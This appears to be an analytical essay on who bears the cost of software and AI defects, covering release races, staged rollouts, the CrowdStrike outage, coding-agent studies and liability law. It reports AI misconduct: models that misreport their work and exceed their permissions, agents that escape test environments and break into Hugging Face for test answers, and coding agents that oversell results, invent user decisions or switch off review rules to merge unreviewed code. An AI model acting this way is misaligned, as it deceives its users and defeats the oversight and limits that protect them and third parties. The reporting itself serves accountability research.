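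This condition fits the race model. If the rival is more than a month behind, the company can spend a month testing without losing customers to it, and the threshold falls back from 55% to 25%. If the rival is ready now, a company that waits alone loses $100,000, and the public still suffers from the rival's defects.

But if every developer adopted the same condition, nobody would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut testing is greatest. A company that judges its own lead could also find reasons to think it was too small. An unconditional promise, if competitors believed it, would give them some reason to expect that they could slow down together.

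Even after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused some of its riskier RL training for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September its executives called for AI developers to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the proposal, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. This is the response the race model would suggest, because each company loses less by waiting if its rivals wait too. Either company could still release first despite supporting the proposal.

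### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model would use external tools when this was unsafe.

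The new model overstepped its permissions, but it was also more capable of finishing demanding tasks without help and less "lazy" when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its permissions. Overstepping could have raised the new model's score if the score counted only finished tasks.

OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can hold back a more capable model in a competitive market. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the launch had been days or weeks away. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products and competes with Anthropic for programmers' attention. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI launched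 an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

But OpenAI probably lost less by waiting than a company with nothing else to sell would have. It had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, had just added two other models, and said that more would follow soon. Another incident would also have been unusually damaging. Israel National News notes that OpenAI had been under closer scrutiny since July, when its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In the delay example, these conditions correspond to a smaller loss from waiting and a larger share of the harm from shipping.

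The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's account. The reports give no test scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or whether OpenAI would have applied the same standard if a rival had just released something better. They also don't mention a new release date. Mint reports that OpenAI had separately stopped training and tool use with its most powerful models after an incident on 20 September involving a different model.

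OpenAI also slowed the release of the earlier GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model might be able to discover and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of such concerns.

Anthropic's policy change is the clearer evidence that rivalry affects decisions about safety, because its condition refers directly to competitors. OpenAI's decisions show that rivalry doesn't always determine the outcome. None of these cases shows how many weeks competition has cut from testing, since nobody knows how long the companies would have tested without rivals.

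### A procedure for release decisions

A producer can make it harder to give in to this pressure by settling the rules before anyone knows the results.

1. List the findings that will block a release, whatever the expected sales. They should include any credible risk of death, serious injury or other harm that a later fix can't undo, and any clear decline in safety compared with the version already on sale. For an AI agent, exceeding its permissions or misreporting its actions should also count.
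2. Audit a random sample of outputs and estimate the cost of the other defects, with a range for each estimate. Put the costs to the producer, users and the public in separate columns, and base the decision on the total. If the decision changes within the range, find out more before shipping.
3. Compare shipping now with more than one alternative. The producer might remove a faulty feature, sell the product only for uses in which the defect is harmless, or delay for two weeks instead of a month.
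4. Give the veto over unquantified concerns to someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch.
5. Release in stages, and decide beforehand what will stop the rollout, who can stop it and how quickly they can act.

These checks can start before public release. OpenAI says it introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block even internal use. This makes sense for a model that can do damage while its developers are using it.

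A staged rollout is mainly useful for finding unknown defects. If the company in the delay example shipped to a tenth of its users now and the rest a month later, society would gain $216,000 compared with releasing to everyone now, but $240,000 if everyone waited. When the known defects justify a delay, the company should fix them before releasing to anyone.

Suppose instead that a product will have a million users, and an undiscovered defect will seriously harm one in 10,000 of them in the first week. A full release would harm about 100 people. If the company starts with 1% of users, it can expect one case, but there is a 37% chance that none will occur and the defect will stay hidden. With 3% of users, it can expect three cases and has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If it recognises only half the cases, it needs 6% of users for the same chance.

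The early users also have to resemble the later ones, and each stage has to last long enough for harm to appear. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says OpenAI started with businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. A few days may give those businesses a head start, but would reveal little about harm that develops over weeks of use.

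Someone also has to look for the right kind of harm and act on it. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update reached only a small number of users, but it measured mostly whether they liked the update. In the 20 September incident, an AI agent in training got around the restrictions on its internet access. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the training run. Estimates of how much damage each stage of a rollout could do should include this reaction time.

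Some releases can't be reversed. When OpenAI delayed a model with publicly downloadable weights (the model's internal numbers), Samaa TV quoted Altman as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". After publishing the weights, a developer can't withdraw the copies or make anyone install a fix, so it should find the serious defects beforehand. It can still test the model in stages by first offering access through its own servers.

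## Working out who bears the cost of a released defect

The delay example in the previous section assumes the company bears a tenth of the harm its defects do. To find the real share, an auditor can follow one defect from release to repair and record who ends up paying each cost. The costs come from finding the defect, working around it until it is fixed, the harm it does, the repair, disputes over who should pay, and lost trust.

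The table uses hypothetical amounts to show who bears the cost of the error in the pharmacy file that said "12 tablet" instead of "1/2 tablet". In this example, a patient took the wrong dose and needed hospital treatment. The software company paid $10,000 to settle the pharmacy's claim, and the pharmacy switched to a rival supplier. Negative amounts are gains.

| Cost | Software company | Pharmacy | Public |
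|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault | $0 | $600 | $0 |
| Checking prescriptions by hand until the fix | $0 | $4,000 | $0 |
| The patient's treatment and lost wages | $0 | $0 | $21,000 |
| Writing and installing the fix | $2,000 | $1,500 | $0 |
| Lawyers | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Settlement | $10,000 | −$10,000 | $0 |
| Lost customer | $8,000 | $0 | −$8,000 |
| Total | $25,000 | $1,100 | $13,000 |

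The public column includes the patient, the taxpayers who fund the hospital, and the rival, which gains the profit that the software company loses.

The settlement and the lost customer only move money from one party to another. The other rows are added costs because they use up time and resources that nobody gets back. If each party reported its losses before any gains, the sum would be $57,100. Subtracting the $18,000 in transfers leaves $39,100 as the total cost of the defect.

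The company bears 64% of that cost, but the patient receives nothing from it. The company's share depends heavily on what the pharmacy does. If the pharmacy had neither made a claim nor left, the company would have paid only for writing the fix, which is 7% of a total of $29,100.

Some of these costs are much easier to trace than others. The company's accounts will show what it spent on the fix, lawyers and the settlement. The pharmacy will have its lawyer's bill but may have no record of the hours its staff spent checking prescriptions, and the patient may never learn that software caused the wrong dose. A ledger that relies on existing accounts will therefore tend to overstate the producer's share. Schneier on Security mentions other costs that buyers of insecure software bear, including extra security products, consultants and dozens of minor inconveniences.

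### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon security software on 19 July 2024. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, banks, broadcasters and thousands of other organisations. According to ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed*, 97% of the machines were believed to be working again by 24 July, but some companies took weeks to recover fully, partly because they had to roll back or reset devices.

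| Cost | CrowdStrike | Customers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the fault and working round it | Not reported separately | Staff time, cancelled flights | Stranded passengers |
| Harm done | Not reported separately | An estimated $5.4 billion, which may include some of the other customer costs | Lost time and missed plans, with no total |
| Repair | Part of $178 million | Resetting machines, including 40,000 servers at Delta Air Lines | None known |
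| Disputes | Part of $178 million, plus payments by insurers | Legal fees | Time of courts and regulators |
| Lost trust | No clear lasting loss of business | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The $178 million comes from CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its annual report of March 2026. The company recorded $60.1 million of expenses from the incident in the year to January 2025 and $117.7 million in the following year, after subtracting expected insurance payments. The note doesn't break down these expenses by purpose. Disputes probably account for much of the total, because the expenses nearly doubled after almost all the computers were working again, and CrowdStrike expects to pay more for lawyers and other professional services.

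On these figures, CrowdStrike bore about 3% of the combined cost, but this is only a rough guide. ITPro gives the $5.4 billion estimate without a method, so it's unclear which companies it covers or whether it subtracts sales that were only postponed. CrowdStrike also offered customers "commitment packages", which would raise its share if included, but the note doesn't give their value. Including the passengers' lost time would lower CrowdStrike's share.

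Contracts help explain why the share is so small. Biczók and colleagues say that a software vendor's liability to a customer is typically capped at the price of the contract. According to a report they quote, legal experts broadly agree that CrowdStrike's terms probably limit what it owes a customer to what that customer paid. Under such a cap, a customer that paid $100,000 and lost $5 million could recover at most 2% of its loss. CrowdStrike has made settlement offers to some customers, but it describes the total as immaterial and says its insurance will cover all of it.

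Delta suffered especially badly. AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that the airline cancelled an estimated 7,000 flights in five days, affecting more than a million customers, and that Delta estimates its losses at over $500 million. ITPro gives the number of cancelled flights as 5,000. An auditor can't just add Delta's figure to the passengers' losses, because that figure includes lost revenue and compensation. A refund moves part of the loss from the passenger to Delta, and when a passenger flew with another airline, the fare went to that airline. A night spent on an airport floor is an additional loss, and a refund doesn't remove it.

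Delta's preparations may also have affected the size of its loss. United Airlines cancelled only about 1,500 flights, and most other airlines were back to normal within a few days. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta turned down their help, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. The ledger shows that Delta bore the loss, but not how much of it was CrowdStrike's fault.

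The courts have so far moved little of the cost back to CrowdStrike. In January 2026, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a suit by CrowdStrike's shareholders, and that judgment is now final. The same judge had dismissed the airline passengers' suit in June 2025, finding that a federal law on airline deregulation overrode their claims, and the passengers appealed. Delta's suit survived in part, and the two sides were still gathering evidence in March 2026. CrowdStrike has also sued Delta. AJC reported in June 2026 that the passengers' and Delta's cases were still open, and that the US Department of Transportation had closed its investigation of Delta after finding that passengers received prompt refunds.

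After a customer has paid for a loss, insurance may shift it again or leave it with the customer. In Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*, an insurer argues that it owes United nothing because third parties have already compensated the airline in full. If the insurer is right, the ledger should show only a small loss for United and a larger one for those third parties. This is the insurer's argument in a court case, not a finding.

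Lost trust has been hard to detect in CrowdStrike's sales. For the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, which began in February 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) reported $256 million of net new recurring revenue, a record for a first quarter, and "continued strong retention". Customers may have forgiven the outage or found it too expensive to switch, and sales might have been even higher without the outage. In its second-quarter results, more than two years after the outage, CrowdStrike (2026) still listed costs or recoveries from the incident among the items that its adjusted financial forecasts leave out.

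### Checking AI output and doing it again

Users of AI spend time checking sound outputs as well as defective ones. Suppose an AI agent reports that it has finished a task, and a third of such reports are false. Checking a report takes ten minutes, while acting on a false one wastes two hours. Checking saves time if more than one report in 12 is false, so the user checks them all and spends 30 minutes for each false report found.

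If only one report in 20 were false, trusting them all would be quicker than checking each one. The user would lose two hours to each false one, an average of six minutes per report. That would be an improvement, but each false report would do more damage because nobody would be looking for it.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for harms of this kind in 20,574 logged sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model, GPT-5.4, to find episodes in which a developer objected to something an AI coding agent had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates as unsupported, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

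| Cost of the episode | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Only the developer's effort or trust | 90.5% |
| Damage that was easy to reverse | 8.4% |
| Damage that was hard to reverse | 0.07% (11 episodes) |
| Other or impossible to tell | 1.0% |

The user therefore bore nearly all of these losses, which no company's accounts would show. In about 49 episodes, the damage reached systems outside the project. The 11 serious cases included an agent that rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

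The logs show a fix in only 9.3% of episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent corrected the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% it did so unprompted. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety depends on developers' oversight. But they included an episode only if a developer objected or made a correction, so they would have missed most of the mistakes that agents caught first.

The study also can't show how much the episodes burdened developers, because it didn't measure the time they lost. In a sample of 100 episodes labelled by experts, the model's ratings of the severity of the damage matched theirs in only 64. The developers chose to make their logs public, so they may not be typical, and the logs leave out faults that developers fixed without comment.

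Another measure is how much of the agents' work developers keep. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of *SWE-chat*, a collection of about 6,000 sessions from open-source developers, which found that 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits. The other 56% wasn't necessarily defective, since developers also discard working code when they change their minds.

Code that passes its tests can still leave work for the user. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues it attempted, but none of the patches that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. The model is old, and the later study described above found that maintainers would merge about half of the patches that passed.

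Reports and presentations have no test suite, so an employer who wants to know how much time staff lose to bad AI output has to measure it another way. The employer can choose documents at random, have the recipients record the minutes they spend checking and correcting each one, and do the same for documents written without AI. Only the difference is attributable to AI, and the employer should compare it with the time the writers saved. This method is more reliable than asking staff how many hours they lose, because their answers would depend on memory and on what each person considers bad. If a company selling a remedy ran the survey, it would also benefit from a high figure.

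### Agents that overstate their success

A false report of success can delay the discovery of a defect until someone has relied on it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research organisation Transluce, measures how often agents make such reports in about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own work. It defines *overselling* as giving a reasonable user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports, when the agent could have reported accurately. For example, an agent oversells if it says all tests passed when it never ran them.

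| Sessions | Any overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat (4,788) | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own (3,627) | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The conclusion of *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives 1.8% as though it applied to all the sessions, but the rate of severe cases across both sets is about 1.1%. The two sets' rates also differ so much that neither is a safe estimate for another company. The two groups of users gave different models different tasks.

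Much of the overselling probably harmed users very little. Under the rules, a false claim counts even if the agent corrects it soon afterwards. In one borderline case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't see the page, but the user could check the link at a glance.

Transluce labeled a case "severe" if the consequences were serious or if the agent's conduct was flagrant, so a severe case may have done little harm. In one, a planning agent asked a user 16 questions through a broken tool and received only blank answers. It then invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. The user noticed, and the agent's work was easy to undo.

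Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions, and Transluce had a second model challenge its severe verdicts. The researchers also compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand. The percentages are based on the judge's counts, without the correction for errors described earlier.

Transluce also looked for agents that weakened the review of their own work without permission. It found this in 14.7% of SWE-chat sessions, with 1.9% severe. One agent switched off a rule requiring a reviewer's approval, merged its code, which automatically deployed it unreviewed, and then switched the rule back on. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's instructions included unusually explicit review rules for agents to break.

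Tang and colleagues found inaccurate reports of progress in 22.6% of their episodes. This figure isn't comparable with Transluce's 34.7%, because Tang and colleagues counted episodes that drew an objection, while Transluce counted sessions whether or not the user noticed the problem. A false report that the user hasn't noticed may still do most of its harm later. The studies also share some data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

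Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often overall, but a growing share of their objections concerned inaccurate reports. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and finished tasks more than honest reporting, which is harder to measure. They did not test this explanation.

### People who never asked for the output

The person who checks an AI output is often not the person who chose to use AI. Suppose an open-source project pays $500 for each genuine security flaw reported. If producing a report with AI costs the sender $1, sending it is profitable whenever the flaw has more than a one in 500 chance of being real. At close to those odds, a maintainer who needs an hour to investigate each report could spend about 500 hours for every real flaw. The bounty pays nothing for false reports, but as with the hasty piece-rate worker, that isn't enough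 to deter them.

If a lawyer files a document citing a case that an AI model invented, the opposing lawyer has to search for the case, and the judge may have to as well. The opposing client pays for their lawyer's time, and taxpayers pay for the judge's. An order to repay the opponent's fees would shift part of the cost to the lawyer who filed the document, but it wouldn't recover the lost time.

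Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, bore costs from another company's test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into its systems to get the answers to a test they were taking. Weil writes in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that the models reached limited internal data and credentials and that the cleanup could be expensive. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't identify the models until OpenAI came forward, five days after the break-in became public.

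Hugging Face had bought nothing involved in the test, so it got no discount for bearing the risk, and it had no contract with OpenAI that assigned the cost. Weil, a law professor who wants stricter liability for AI developers, says Hugging Face didn't seem inclined to sue. If it doesn't, it will bear its own costs unless OpenAI pays voluntarily. Weil doesn't estimate how large those costs are. One of the models was still unreleased, so counting costs only from a product's release date would miss some of the harm it does.

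### What users gain from imperfect products

A record of a product's defects leaves out its benefits. Suppose a buyer can choose between a $50 program that causes $25 worth of trouble on average and a $100 program without faults. The cheaper one saves the buyer $25 overall, and more if it is available sooner. An auditor who counts the $25 of trouble should also count the $50 saved on the price.

Some buyers seem to prefer this bargain. In the discussion below Schneier's essay, a software developer said that clients would have laughed at a bid that included the cost of doing the work properly. This is only one person's recollection, and it doesn't show whether the clients understood the risks. CrowdStrike's strong sales are consistent with customers valuing Falcon despite the outage, but don't show whether they would have preferred more testing.

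A company deciding whether to use Falcon should weigh the risk of another outage against all the attacks the software might prevent. When CrowdStrike decides how long to test an update, it should count only the protection customers would lose during the delay. Falcon could therefore be well worth buying even if CrowdStrike should have delayed that particular update.

Benefits to the buyer don't offset harm to other people. Another of Schneier's readers argued that insecure software creates an externality when criminals take over the buyer's computer and use it against someone else, but not when the trouble falls on the buyer who chose it. Likewise, an airline may get a good deal on its security software while its passengers bear part of the risk. The passengers benefit from the low price only if the airline passes on some of the savings, for example through lower fares.

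## Making producers bear more of the cost

The software company in the delay example bore 10% of the harm from its defects, and it would have waited a month if it had borne 25%. The table compares the main ways to change its calculation.

| Instrument | What it adds to the cost of a defect | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Payments the producer has promised to buyers | It gives bystanders nothing, and the producer usually writes the terms |
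| Negligence | Damages for harm that reasonable care would have prevented | The victim has to show what reasonable care would have been |
| Strict liability | Damages for harm from a defect, however careful the producer was | It works only if victims can trace the harm and the producer can pay |
| Safety rules and audits | A fine or a ban on sales, even before any harm occurs | The regulator has to know what to require, and producers have little reason to do more |
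| Insurance | A premium in place of an uncertain loss | Careful and careless producers may pay the same premium |

Each defect in the example does $5,000 of harm, of which the company bears $500. A warranty that paid buyers another $750 per defect would bring the company to the 25% threshold. Buyers could also take a generous warranty as evidence of quality, because it costs less to honour when a product has few defects.

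### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less than reasonable care. Economists usually treat a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it prevents. The month's delay would cost society $160,000 and prevent $400,000 of harm, so shipping now would be negligent. A second month would cost more than it saved, so the company could ship after the first without being negligent. Under strict liability, it would pay for all the harm its defects caused, whenever it shipped.

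The next table assumes that every victim claims successfully and that nobody has to pay lawyers. The figures for waiting include the $100,000 of lost sales.

| Rule | Company's cost if it ships now | Company's cost if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| No further liability | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Negligence | $420,000 | $120,000 |
| Strict liability | $600,000 | $300,000 |

Negligence and strict liability both make waiting $300,000 cheaper than shipping now, but they differ in who pays for the 40 defects that remain after the delay. Users and the public bear $180,000 of that harm under negligence and none under strict liability.

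This difference affects whether a company sells the product at all. Suppose the product, after the month of testing, is worth only $150,000 to society, all of which the company keeps as profit. The remaining defects do $200,000 of harm, so society would be better off without the product. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken reasonable care bears only $20,000 of that harm and sells the product anyway. Under strict liability, it wouldn't sell it. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that negligence rules can make producers careful but don't stop them from doing too much of a dangerous activity.

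Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to work out how much testing would have been reasonable. The producer usually holds the records needed to answer that question. But in product cases the victim still has to prove a defect. American courts often decide whether a design is defective by comparing its risks with the cost of a safer one, which is close to asking whether the producer was careless.

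Users can prevent some harm too. In the earlier example, ten minutes spent checking an AI agent's report could save two hours of wasted work. If the vendor had to pay for those two hours, the user would have no reason to check. The usual remedy is to reduce or refuse compensation when the victim was careless. Shavell showed that strict liability with such a defence can lead both sides to take proper care. But a liability rule cannot also make both sides choose the right amount of activity, such as how many agents to sell and how many tasks to give them.

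### When victims can't trace the harm or the producer can't pay

The patient in the pharmacy example may never learn that software caused the wrong dose, and so may never sue. If victims recover a tenth of the $4,500 that each defect costs them, the company's share rises from 10% to 19%, and it still ships early. Victims would have to recover at least a sixth of their losses to reach the 25% threshold, and half to reach the 55% threshold in the race between two companies. A court could make up for missing claims by multiplying the damages. If one victim in ten succeeds, that victim would have to receive ten times the loss, and the court would need a good estimate of how many victims never sue.

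Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) deals with producers that can't pay in full for the harm they might cause. Suppose an AI developer with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected payment is only $500,000. A $5 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the developer only $250,000 in expected payments, so the developer wouldn't buy it, even under strict liability.

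Compulsory insurance can help. If the developer had to carry $1 billion of cover, the safeguard would cut the insurer's expected payments by $5 million. The safeguard would then pay for itself if the insurer could check that it was in place and lowered the premium by the full $5 million. Otherwise, the government can require the safeguard directly. A safety rule doesn't depend on tracing harm or on the developer's wealth, so it is most useful for rare disasters and for small losses spread over many people.

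### How licence terms keep losses with users

Software licences usually offer the program "as is", exclude compensation for lost profits and limit any other compensation to the program's price. These terms let vendors leave buyers' losses out of their calculations. US courts also generally reject non-contract claims when a defective product has caused only financial loss, so a business with a defective program has little to rely on except the contract the vendor wrote.

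In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), Washington State's Supreme Court enforced a licence term that limited a customer's recovery for a software bug to the price of the software. The customer, a construction company, had used Timberline's program to prepare a bid, and the bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. The court enforced the term even though other customers had run into the same bug and Timberline had already sent some of them a newer version.

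AI agents raise the same problem. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent. A large customer may knowingly accept such a term in return for a lower price, but a consumer who clicks "agree" can rarely negotiate. Bystanders have agreed to nothing, so a licence can't take away their right to sue, but outside product liability law they usually have to prove negligence.

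### The European Union's new product liability law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires EU countries to make producers strictly liable for defective products, including software. It covers products that first go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous 1985 directive.

According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product even when the vendor runs it in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information and bare source code are not products. Liability for a chatbot's dangerous advice is therefore open to argument, because an injured user's lawyer would call the advice a software malfunction and the company could call it information.

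A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless. A contract can't limit what the producer owes the victim.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
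| Damage to property | Yes, except the product itself and property used only for work |
| Lost or corrupted data | Only if nobody used the data for work |
| Purely financial loss, breach of privacy or discrimination | Not by themselves |

In the pharmacy example, the patient could claim for the injury. If the pharmacy had neither claimed nor changed supplier, the software company would have borne 7% of the total cost. Paying the patient's $21,000 as well would have raised its share to 79%, before legal fees. The company would owe the patient the full amount even if a pharmacist should have noticed the error, because another party's mistake doesn't reduce the producer's liability. A court could reduce the award if the patient was at fault.

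The pharmacy would get nothing under the directive, because only natural persons can claim in their own right and the file was for professional use. Most of the losses in the CrowdStrike outage were also business losses. Even if the new law had applied, the airlines would have had to rely on their contracts, and passengers could not have claimed under it for lost time alone.

The directive makes some of the release strategies described earlier more expensive. A producer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use this defense if the defect was caused by its own software update, or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety while it still controlled the product. A vendor that stops patching to make customers buy the next version could therefore have to pay for resulting injuries.

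A producer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is what was discoverable, so a producer gains nothing by choosing not to look. But releasing a better version later doesn't in itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

Victims also get help proving their claims. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant records, and will presume a defect if the company fails to. The court also presumes a defect when the product has obviously malfunctioned or broken a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. Victims have three years to sue from when they learn, or should have learned,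 of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or after 25 years for injuries that were slow to appear.

### Uneven progress among EU countries

A directive works through national laws, and many countries are behind in passing them. About two months before the deadline of 9 December 2026, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Another 12 countries had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company.

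Germany published its new product liability law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to demand evidence from suppliers and regulators as well as from the company the victim is suing. An independent expert can examine secrets such as source code and training data without showing them to the other side, at least at first. These rules could help a victim injured by a model that one company trained and another built into its product.

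Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that an Italian decree in force since 30 September lets people harmed by an AI system obtain evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly. Britain is still consulting. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission proposed strict liability for software and AI in October and expects to issue its final report in late 2027.

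The EU directive would have done little for Hugging Face after OpenAI's models broke into its systems, because Hugging Face is a company and one of the models was still unreleased. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, notes that such incidents have intensified the debate about harm done during testing. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026. One of them, Kim van Sparrentak, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook, although parts of it are not yet in force. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework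 for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of software and connected devices. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not release a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, even if releasing it first and fixing it later would be profitable. From then on, they must also provide security updates during a support period, usually at least five years.

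The duty to report problems has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer has 24 hours to give an early warning once it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe security incident has occurred. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that a fuller notice is due within 72 hours and a final report later. The duty covers products already on sale. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, the manufacturer also has to tell affected users. This gives buyers some of the information they lack in a market for lemons. But the manufacturer only has to report a problem once it becomes aware of it, so one that monitors its products poorly will report later.

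Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The inspection condition from the section on repairs also applies here. A 5% chance of a €15 million fine has an expected cost of €750,000, which won't deter a violation that saves the company more. The act also covers only security, so a program that turns "1/2 tablet" into "12 tablet" could fully comply with it.

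A broader audit rule could require someone the developer can't replace to judge random samples of an AI model's accepted outputs. That would catch many kinds of defects, but a fixed pass mark would become a target. Major AI companies have signed an agreement with the White House on responsible development, but KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that it isn't binding. It therefore adds no direct penalty for defects.

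### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents during testing. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. The state says this created a public nuisance (a danger to the community) and broke California's law against unfair business practices.

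No court has ruled on these claims. According to KPBS, OpenAI has admitted that before the Hugging Face attack it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The state also says OpenAI told it that the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents by the time of the suit, and adds that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks.

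IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state seeks court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the return of any profits from unlawful practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. The count could be much higher if each misleading statement or affected person is a separate violation. Otherwise, the orders and the return of profits would affect OpenAI's incentives far more than the penalties.

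OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has found. This objection has some economic merit. In the race example, if only one company had to bear more of the harm, it might wait while its rival shipped, and the rival's defects would still harm the public. The objection is a weaker defence against a claim about OpenAI's own conduct.

### Are chatbots products?

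Several other suits concern harm to ChatGPT's users. Seven filed in California in November 2025 claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* alleges that the company put speed to market ahead of users' safety. These allegations concern the release decision itself, and internal records could help a court test them.

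Florida's claims against OpenAI include negligence and strict liability, as PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also includes both claims and alleges a defective design and a failure to warn. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product. If courts agree, the plaintiffs would lose their strict product liability claims and have to prove negligence or some other wrong.

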